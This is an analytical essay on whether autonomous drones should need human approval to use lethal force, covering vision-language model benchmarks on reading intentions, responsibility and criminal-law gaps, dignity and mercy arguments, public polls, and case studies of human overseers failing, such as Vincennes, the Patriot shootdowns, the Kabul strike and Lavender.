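Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait to be shot at before it fires. It does not panic, want revenge for a dead friend, or cling to its first impression because the alternative is frightening. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software between the part that plans an attack and the weapon, which would block any attack that broke a rule. He expected such a robot to break the law less often than people do, but not to be perfect.

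Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a scholar of international law, writes that critics of autonomous weapons tend to imagine a human soldier who "perceives the world accurately" and "understands rationally". Heller argues that emotions and biases distort real soldiers' perception and understanding, and expects machines to become better than soldiers at following the law.

Arkin is surely right that fear makes people shoot too early, but it is less clear how much this supports autonomous drones, because remotely piloted drones already remove much of the fear. A pilot several kilometres from the target can also wait before shooting, since waiting too long would lose only the aircraft. The comparison with a frightened rifleman therefore supports using drones in general more than it supports removing their operators.

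A harder problem for the governor is that it can block an attack on a surrendering soldier only if another component has already recognised the surrender. The rule "do not attack people who are surrendering" takes one line to write, and nearly all the difficulty lies in determining whether someone is surrendering. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy argues that the rules are demanding too, because they differ in kind, the meaning of their terms varies, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. For example, a rule against striking hospitals is fairly definite, whereas whether harm is "excessive" depends on the plan, the alternatives and what the attack would achieve.

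### How well current models read behaviour

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, can do much more than assign labels. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained a small one, with 4 billion parameters, to choose among five explanations of what people in everyday videos were trying to do. In one clip, a man points at a screen to guide a child's attention. The model chose correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for human participants.

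This result counts against the claim that software cannot infer intentions at all, but two details limit how far it applies to a battlefield. An older language model that never saw the videos scored 52 percent on the same questions, where guessing would score 20, so many of the answers could be inferred from the wording alone. Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the person in the video is not being deceptive. That is reasonable for a household robot, but a fighter may dress as a farmer to hide his intentions.

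Hidden motives feature more in *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which uses clips from a video game where the player's choices change the story. The best model identified characters' intentions in 85 percent of cases, against 93 percent for people, a difference of six answers on the 74 questions of this type. The gap was wider on questions about what would have happened if a character had acted differently, with the best model scoring 62 percent and people 88 percent.

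One of those questions was about what would happen if the police refused to withdraw a helicopter hovering over a tense stand-off. GPT-4o chose an answer about the downwash from the rotors, but the correct answer was that the helicopter's presence would make the other character more agitated. Drones also agitate people, so someone who runs when a drone appears may be a fighter with something to hide or a farmer who has seen what drones do. When Huang and colleagues muted the clips, the accuracy of the one model they tested this way fell by about 6 percent. Drone footage usually lacks speech too, because the drone is too far away to record it.

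The view from above makes the task harder. Dai and colleagues found that humans correctly answered 89 percent of questions about the intentions of people in drone footage, while the best of 16 models answered 58 percent correctly and guessing would give 25 percent. Some models confused attackers with defenders. Extra viewpoints did not reliably help. When ten of the models were given both an aerial and a ground view, seven did worse than they had with the better view alone. This is a problem for the system Ramos would have liked in 2009, which would have to combine feeds and notice where they conflict.

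Newer models have improved on parts of this. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Drone-PUR*, tested 22 general-purpose models on drone images in October 2026 and compared them with people who could zoom in. The best scores show where the difficulty lies:

| Task | Best general model | Humans | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a marked object | 94% | 98% | 25% |
| Inferring the activity or situation | 79% | 97% | 20% |
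| Explaining the cause of what is visible | 76% | 97% | 20% |
| Judging heading, turns and relative position | 36% | 96% | 25% |

The last row applies to the trucks leaving the town. An observer who cannot tell which way a vehicle is heading cannot distinguish a retreat from an attack on the flank. The direction would be easier to determine from the video of a drone tracking the column than from a still image, because software can compute it from movement.

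These tests understate what models can do in some ways. Wu and colleagues discarded questions that most of a group of small models could answer, so the remaining ones are unusually hard, and none of the tests included the strongest models available in late 2026. The tests also overstate what models can do, because they let the models choose from a short list of answers, which a drone over a village would not have. None of the tests had a category for surrender or for wounded soldiers, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a model would recognise either.

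Even a good score may be too low to justify a decision to kill. Suppose 10 people out of 1,000 in a village intend to attack, and an observer judges each person correctly 85 percent of the time. The observer would flag 8.5 of the attackers and 148.5 of the others, so about 95 percent of the people flagged would be harmless. If the observer were right 93 percent of the time, as people were on the game's intent questions, 88 percent of those flagged would still be harmless. Scores on multiple-choice questions do not translate directly into these error rates, but the arithmetic applies to both humans and machines. Neither should fire based on a look alone, and the usual remedy is to gather more information by watching for longer or asking someone who knows the village.

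### Cannot in principle, cannot yet, cannot on board

People who say software cannot understand the intentions of people on the ground may mean that no software ever could, that today's software cannot do it reliably, or that software small enough to run on a drone cannot.

The evidence does not show that software can never judge what people in drone video mean to do. A small model has already beaten human participants on one set of intent questions, and nobody has identified a type of behaviour that people can read from video but software never will. Some facts, such as what is under a tarpaulin or where a driver is going, cannot be seen in the video, so a human operator also has to get them from another source.

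Proportionality is the best candidate for a limit in principle on what can be automated. Engineers can train and test a recogniser because people agree on which pictures show trucks. Experienced commanders would disagree about whether eight expected civilian deaths are excessive for destroying one gun battery, so there are no agreed answers to train or test against. A model could learn to predict what most commanders would say, but testing its accuracy cannot establish whether an army should treat that prediction as the decision.

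For the other four judgements, "cannot yet" fits the evidence best. Models name objects in drone images almost as well as people do, but are much worse at working out what is going on. Chateigner (2026) also limits the legal point to present systems, writing in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* that humanitarian law presupposes capacities for judgement "that current AI systems lack". Because this argument depends on what AI can do now, it needs regular checking. In its commentary *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that rules based on the state of technology would run into trouble as machines improved. The models that Dai and colleagues tested were a year old by the end of 2026, so some of their scores probably no longer describe what the best systems can do.

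Computing power is more limited on board a drone. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, starts from the concern that a model that does well in a data centre may fail badly on a small computer in combat. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the better of two models with 2 billion parameters inferred the situation correctly in 60 percent of cases, compared with 79 percent for the best large model. LiteVLA-H, the model built for use on board a drone, has about an eighth as many parameters as those two smaller models.

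Training on drone images narrows some of these gaps. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on heading and position from 36 to 51 percent, and lifted its overall score above that of every general-purpose model in the comparison. The model's score on inferring the situation rose only two points, to 71 percent. Small models seem to learn what things look like from above more easily than they learn to tell what people are doing.

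A radio link that can carry a drone's pictures to a large model could also carry them to a person. Without a link, the drone can use only the model on board, and no one can check that model's answer.

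## Arguments for a human decision that hold even if machines judge well

Even if a drone's software could interpret an order and the people below as well as an experienced officer, many people would still want a human to decide whether to use force, for reasons that do not depend on accuracy. They hold that someone must answer for a killing, that a person is owed another person's consideration before being killed, that legal duties fall on people, or that soldiers sometimes hold back when the rules would let them shoot.

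### Who answers for a wrongful strike

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It has perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. The argument runs:

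1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a truly autonomous weapon kills wrongly, nobody can fairly answer for it.
3. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise partly on respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. The premise also has a practical basis, because courts can deter war crimes only if they have someone to prosecute.

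For the second premise, Sparrow considers each party that might be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it may do things they could not predict. Blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander's order did not determine what the weapon chose. Sparrow thinks the weapon itself cannot be punished, because punishment requires an offender who can suffer. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

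The obvious reply is that the commander who launched the weapon should answer for it. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons of 2007. He compares them to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the guns to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The drone over the supply road is much closer to a shell than to Sparrow's aircraft. It has no goals of its own, and the officer who entered "military truck" can foresee that it will sometimes pick a baker's truck. Sparrow's argument therefore does not cover drones of this kind, though it would be stronger if drones began to make choices that their users could not foresee.

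Even then, the commander would still be responsible for a lot. A commander who knows that a drone is unpredictable does wrong by launching it over a village, whatever it goes on to do. If the drone is predictable, the commander can foresee what it will do and is responsible for that. The remaining case is a reliable drone that occasionally fails in a way nobody could have expected. Sparrow accepts that wars contain accidents for which no one is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so his objection would not apply to a drone that rarely failed like this.

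Other philosophers have tried to close the responsibility gap. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already shares out responsibility. On that view, a general would answer for accepting a drone's error rate, and an officer for launching it near a clinic. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. Such an agreement may not make it fair to punish someone for what they could not control, but it would give a general good reason to ask hard questions before signing.

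### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Moral blame is easier to assign than criminal guilt. The Asser Institute's *New publication* notice on an article by the international lawyer Marta Bo gives the example of an autonomous weapon meant for tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction, and an officer who expected the weapon to hit tanks had neither. Some national legal systems also convict people who foresaw a harm and accepted the risk. The Rome Statute does not, and the court confirmed this reading in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

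A small calculation shows why knowledge is hard to find in any one person. Say each launch carries a 1 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, independently of the others. The officer who launches one drone expects it to hit no civilians, and will probably be right. Over 500 launches, the chance of at least one such hit is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

The official who accepted the 1 percent figure for the whole fleet could be almost certain that civilians would die. But that official launched none of the drones and could not have known which launch would go wrong.

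A lower standard of proof for intent might not help much. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. According to the Asser Institute, Bo concluded in 2021 that prosecutors still might not be able to meet lower standards of this kind in most cases where people and machines share targeting. One reason is that working with the software changes what operators are aware of. An operator who sees only a box with a high score may never notice the risk that a court would later blame them for ignoring.

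Command responsibility is an alternative, but it is hard to apply to drones. It makes officers liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and did not prevent or punish. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, considered extending it to machines in a 2013 report. But the doctrine is meant for subordinates who plan crimes, which drones do not do. Heyns also doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to predict what the machine would do.

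A supervisor might also see the bus and fail to press the stop button. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that criminal responsibility then depends largely on whether a legal system treats failing to act as equivalent to acting. Additional Protocol I defines the relevant crimes by their result, death or serious injury, which a failure to act can bring about. The Rome Statute instead prohibits the conduct of directing an attack at civilians, and someone who merely watched is harder to describe as having directed anything.

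Accountability gaps also arise when human soldiers make the decisions. Ramos, the platoon leader in Afghanistan, authorised fire that wounded two Rangers, but such an honest mistake is not a war crime. Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that these gaps are not inevitable, with or without AI. An article on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog (ICRC, 2023) proposes that states spell out what users of autonomous weapons must foresee and do, so that a court could tell whether someone had taken an unacceptable risk. Heyns suggested naming the responsible person before launch, fitting recorders and reviewing the footage after every lethal use.

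None of these remedies requires a human to approve each strike, though approval would make a prosecutor's work easier. An officer who looked at a clear picture of a bus and approved the strike would struggle to claim ignorance. But Sparrow points out that approval does not always settle who is responsible. A fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft because software has marked it as hostile is relying on a judgement that somebody or something else made.

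### Dignity

Sparrow's later article *Robots and respect* (2016) reassessed the case against autonomous weapons in terms of respect for the people they target. Heyns had already argued similarly in the United Nations report that even if machines could obey the law of war and save lives on average, it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. If so, Heyns wrote, no other consideration could justify using them.

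One argument is that killing someone, even in war, wrongs them unless a human has considered that person's death and decided on it. Autonomous weapons kill people whom no human has considered, so on this view using them wrongs even enemy soldiers who may lawfully be killed. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), proposes a treaty requiring "an informed and considered human decision" about the lives at stake in every use of force. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes the concern as one about process as well as results. An ICRC expert objected in 2026 that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

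Artillery and landmines make this argument hard to defend. A battery that shells a map square kills people whom the gunners never considered as individuals, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If the first premise is true, much of ordinary warfare wrongs its victims in the same way.

Supporters can accept this conclusion for landmines. Heyns lists the lack of human deliberation among the reasons for banning them, but the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) attributes the ban to their indiscriminate effects. A state could support the ban because mines maim farmers years after a war, without taking a view on whether they violate a soldier's dignity, so the precedent is weaker than Heyns suggests.

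Supporters of a human decision need to explain how autonomous drones differ from artillery. The ICRC contrasts a person who attacks a specific vehicle, at a specific street corner, now, with one who gives a weapon a target description, an area and a period in which to attack. A gunner falls between the two, choosing the place and the time but not the individuals. But a drone operator can set narrower limits than a gunner does. An operator who releases a drone for two minutes over a trench that scouts have watched all morning may know more about who will die than a gunner who shells a map square until dawn. The difference seems to depend on how long before the death the person decides and how much they know about who will die, and both are matters of degree.

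The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) raises a different doubt, that the violation of dignity would usually be invisible, because a soldier under attack by a drone cannot tell whether a person approved the strike. But people can be wronged without ever learning of it, as when a friend betrays a secret. The article also notes that China's written submissions to UN talks contained essentially all the objections in the ICRC's report except the one about dignity. This omission points to a practical difficulty in basing a worldwide treaty on dignity.

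The dignity argument is least persuasive when following it would lead to more deaths. If strikes approved by humans killed ten civilians a month in a district, and autonomous strikes with the same military results would kill five, the argument would still support human approval. But the district's inhabitants, not knowing which of them would be killed, would have good reason to prefer the machines. The ICRC responds that claims of lower risk to civilians remain contentious without evidence and depend on the circumstances. That reply is fair for now, but it is empirical and would no longer hold if good evidence of lower risk appeared.

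The argument also requires more than putting a person at a screen. Asaro says the person who decides needs time, training and enough information, and must be accountable. Someone who clicks through a list of targets under pressure "may be no better than an automaton". The argument also doesn't distinguish neatly between weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at vehicles, because a driver killed in an ammunition truck has received no more individual consideration than an infantryman killed in a trench. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and restrict those aimed at vehicles, but it acknowledges that the latter can kill the people inside.

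### The law addresses people

Additional Protocol I imposes several precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the law can work only through what people decide and do. People must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination, though machines may carry out technical tasks.

Asaro goes further, arguing that the law requires combatants to deliberate about the lives an action may take, rather than complete a calculation. Even software that always reached the right answer would not fulfil that duty. Asaro compares this to a criminal trial. Defendants have a right to put their case to people who can question the rules as well as apply them, and a machine would take that right away even if its verdicts were always correct.

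If only humans can bear the duty, a human has to make the assessment, but not necessarily at the moment of the strike. A commander could make it before launch. The ICRC reads the law this way, holding that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period of operation, and allow for any reasonably foreseeable change. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits.

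The drone at the bridge shows how demanding this test is. Before launch, the officer would have to be satisfied that attacking any truck near the bridge until 18:00 would be lawful. Anyone fighting for a town can foresee that an ambulance may come for the wounded, so the launch would fail. A ship's captain who switches on a defence system for ten minutes against incoming missiles on an empty sea could pass. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons in settings like the captain's, against missiles, radars or warships and away from civilians.

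The type of target also matters. A warship is a military objective by its nature and will probably still be one when the missile arrives. A farm lorry becomes a military objective only through its use, which may change between launch and strike. People can change status in seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound. ICRC (2026), a working paper for UN talks, warns that weapons aimed at people could breach the ban on "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. This last concern depends partly on software judging badly, because a drone that reliably recognised surrender would remove much of it.

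Assessing an attack only in advance also makes it hard to fulfil the duty to cancel it if it proves unlawful, because someone has to be watching to find out that the target is protected. Gunners can't recall a shell either, but it lands within a minute or so, whereas a loitering munition may wait for hours. The ICRC therefore wants supervision and the ability to intervene in time, in addition to limits set beforehand.

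### Mercy, refusal and speed

While sniping in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers, although the man was a lawful target.

The ICRC points out that a person who controls a weapon can choose not to attack even when the target fits every criterion, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks once the criteria are met. Removing people from the decision therefore removes acts of mercy that the law does not demand. Heyns fears that machines built to meet the minimum standard for soldiers would never exceed it. He also cites the observation that robots do not question their commanders, which matters if a government orders its forces to fire on demonstrators.

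The discretion that lets soldiers spare lawful targets also lets them kill unlawfully. Heyns concedes that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, which is Arkin's main argument for them. Nobody has counted how often soldiers show such mercy or how often they kill unlawfully, so no one can say whether their discretion does more good than harm.

However, armies could require both a human's approval and a software check, so that either could stop a strike. The operator could spare the man with the trousers, and the software could block an operator who wanted to avenge a friend by hitting a house. The army would lose some lawful strikes. Mercy is a reason to let people stop an attack, but not to let them overrule software that has refused one. The operator would also need to see enough of the target to feel pity, which is hard when a person fills only a few dozen pixels.

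Heyns also worries that governments will go to war more readily when none of their own soldiers are at risk. Total deaths could then rise even if each war killed fewer people. But remotely piloted drones have already taken many soldiers out of danger, so this is mainly an argument against armed drones in general.

Human hesitation can also stop a crisis from escalating. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. An automatic response might have started a nuclear war.

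Petrov corrected a machine's mistake, but two automated forces could escalate even if both classified every attack correctly. If one side's drone fired on a border post by accident, the other side's drones would be right to classify it as an attacker, and the first side's drones would be right to classify their response as an attack. The ICRC draws a parallel with "flash crashes" in financial markets, in which automated trading moves prices too fast for human supervisors to prevent the damage. After the crash of May 2010, US regulators introduced automatic pauses for shares whose price moves too sharply, rather than requiring a person to approve each trade. The equivalent for drones might be a cap on the number of attacks, or a rule that they hold fire after the first exchange until a person allows them to resume. The analogy is loose, though, because an enemy has no duty to observe the pause.

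### What the public wants

Opinion polls have some legal relevance through the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a binding test for new weapons or only an ethical guide.

In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for a technology policy think tank, 79 percent of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The figure was 81 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. Giovanni Rocco's *New Poll* reports a survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, in which 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment instead of being left entirely to AI. The first question describes a human approving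 each strike, while a careful decision before launch could satisfy the second. Since the two drew similar support, respondents may want a human involved without having a firm view about when.

Their reasons may also be less fixed than the totals suggest. Three-quarters of Morning Consult's respondents said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. That is an objection to current performance, so some of them might change their minds if performance improved. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that surveys often find opposition, but that experiments in the United States suggest support depends on the situation described. Many of those experiments used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval.

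### Which arguments require approval of each strike

In Asaro's version of the dignity argument, a human must decide on every use of force. Mercy is possible only if someone can see the target and stop the attack at that moment. A person who approves each strike beforehand can do this, and so can a supervisor with a stop button if there is enough time to use it.

A decision made before launch can satisfy the demand for human responsibility if a named commander set the drone's limits and could foresee what it might hit within them. It can also satisfy the law as the ICRC reads it, but only if the commander can be confident that every possible strike would be lawful, which rules out having the drone wait for hours over a busy road. Caps and pauses set in advance could address much of the risk of escalation.

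The case for per-strike approval as a general rule therefore rests mostly on the arguments from dignity and mercy. Both depend on the operator looking at the image and thinking about the person in it before approving the strike.

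## Where human overseers fail

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop tend to picture someone like Stanislav Petrov. Petrov doubted the computer's missile warning in 1983 because he already expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. The third premise of the argument for human direction depends on an ordinary operator, shown a box around a truck and a score of 0.91, having similar outside knowledge and using it.

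Operators can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It leads people to act on wrong recommendations, and to do nothing when a machine misses something and raises no alarm. An operator with this bias could strike a baker's truck that the software had wrongly labelled "military". Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. It could lead an operator to strike a bus that the software had correctly labelled as civilian.

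### Experiments with machine advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions warned that mistakes could kill children.

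In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projected image of it. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. In the second, 423 people online did so 67 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. Since the robot's disagreement was random, participants would have done best to keep their first answers. The robot's manner made little difference. A plain machine that displayed its verdicts in a text box still changed people's minds 65 percent of the time.

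The participants were less foolish than their results suggest. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but nobody told them that its answers were random or which answers were right. They were only about 55 percent confident in their own first answers, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is reasonable to defer to a better adviser when you only half remember a symbol. They could study the final picture for as long as they liked, but it no longer contained the answer. The experiment is better evidence of how little people add when they have nothing to check the advice against.

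In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Respondents had either 7 or 10 seconds. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random. Respondents who received advice changed their answer 23 percent of the time.

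People with some background in AI were the most likely to follow the algorithm. Their estimated chance of switching to follow its advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. These differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. But they suggest that a short introductory course could leave operators more trusting of a machine than no course at all.

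In May 2025 the same researchers and a West Point colleague repeated the test on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough to get the answer right, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, counting those in which the AI was right, against 9 percent for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

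The cadets also rightly paid attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched almost twice as often when it had been tested extensively as when testing was still going on, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than bias. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice counted. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it. The finding on wrong advice is more reliable, though it rests on 20 mistakes by volunteers who were not yet officers.

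### Soldiers and specialists

The largest military test provides evidence against automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky, who co-wrote the study, says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence from war.

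The study is a good reason not to assume that soldiers will approve anything a computer proposes. But it does not establish that they catch its mistakes, because someone can trust a machine slightly less than a colleague and still approve most of its wrong targets. The participants also were not working through a long list of targets during a war.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can badly mislead specialists doing their own job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*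 concludes that experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Other work suggests that experts usually do better than this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. All four studies without bias had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Drone operators are experts with a great deal at stake, which is encouraging, but like the radiologists, they would use a system that is usually right. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has approved 500 genuine military trucks in a row is therefore poorly prepared to catch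 a mistake like the one involving the baker.

People also seem to be more sceptical of a robot's moral judgement than of its ability to identify what is in a picture. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers on military ethics, participants often doubted that a robot understood right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Holbrook's participants, however, had deferred to a robot about what was in a picture. If this difference holds up, soldiers may resist a machine's advice about whom they ought to kill but still accept its identification of a rifle in a man's hands.

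### Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The crew knew that Iranian F-14 fighters flew from there, and they expected an attack. The captain had a little under four minutes to decide. He fired, and the missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

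According to the Navy's inquiry, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian code, but did not identify it as an airliner. Sailors reported it descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code, probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings under fire. This account is less clear-cut than that of Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this.

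The sensor data were right, but the people reading them misread them, much as Ramos's platoon later found the enemy it expected. The aircraft was in a commercial air corridor, and a scheduled flight was running 27 minutes late. Both facts pointed to an airliner, and the human's role was to supply that context. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, did so when he followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

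On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence missile system misclassified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile homing in on its radar, and the crew accepted the classification. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, lacked the equipment to see the wider air picture and believed that they were the target. They fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

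On 2 April a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to both human and machine failures, which the organisation made more likely by relying on the automatic settings by default. The missing context was how rare Iraqi missiles were compared with allied aircraft. A Defense Science Board task force reported to the Pentagon in 2005 that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. As with the few military trucks on the supply road, false alarms were to be expected, and a crew that knew the ratio had reason to doubt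 an alarm. But British investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms.

### Uruzgan and Kabul

People, not software, chose the targets in the two Afghan cases, and those involved had hours to look. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, the crew of an American Predator drone began following three vehicles in Uruzgan province. A US special forces team was several kilometres away, and intercepted radio traffic suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack it. The drone's pilot and camera operator sat in Nevada, and analysts in Florida watched the same video.

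The vehicles carried more than two dozen civilians travelling together. The analysts reported seeing children. The crew questioned this, and the commander on the ground was told of adolescents, whom he could take for fighters. The crew interpreted a stop for prayer as further evidence that the travellers were Taliban. The vehicles were by then driving away from the American team. After more than three hours, helicopters attacked them and killed as many as 23 people. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated, blamed the drone crew for inaccurate reporting and command posts for failing to pass on evidence that the vehicles were no threat.

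The Kabul strike on 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US intelligence expected another attack and had a report about a white Toyota Corolla. Drone operators followed one for eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, visited an office and loaded containers that the operators took for explosives. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. A missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

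The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. A child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child would have been easy to miss.

The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes are the clearest failures of the judgement that human overseers are supposed to provide. In both cases, overseers could see the scene on camera but had to work out why the men had stopped, what was in the containers, or who the driver worked for. Someone else had the answer, an analyst in Florida in one case and an aid worker's employer in the other, but it did not reach or did not persuade the person deciding.

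We cannot infer from these cases how often overseers fail, because investigators study strikes that went wrong and nobody publishes a count of the attacks that operators called off after noticing a child. The cases do show that a person with plenty of time and a clear picture can still misread the scene.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong.

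The Israeli army denied this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to an article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE*, the army's principle is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. This principle is compatible with the officers' account, because a commander who spends only 20 seconds on a target still makes the final decision.

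Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, automation bias may be the wrong explanation. When the rules allow an officer to approve a name after a brief look, an officer who does so is following them, and responsibility moves up to whoever wrote them.

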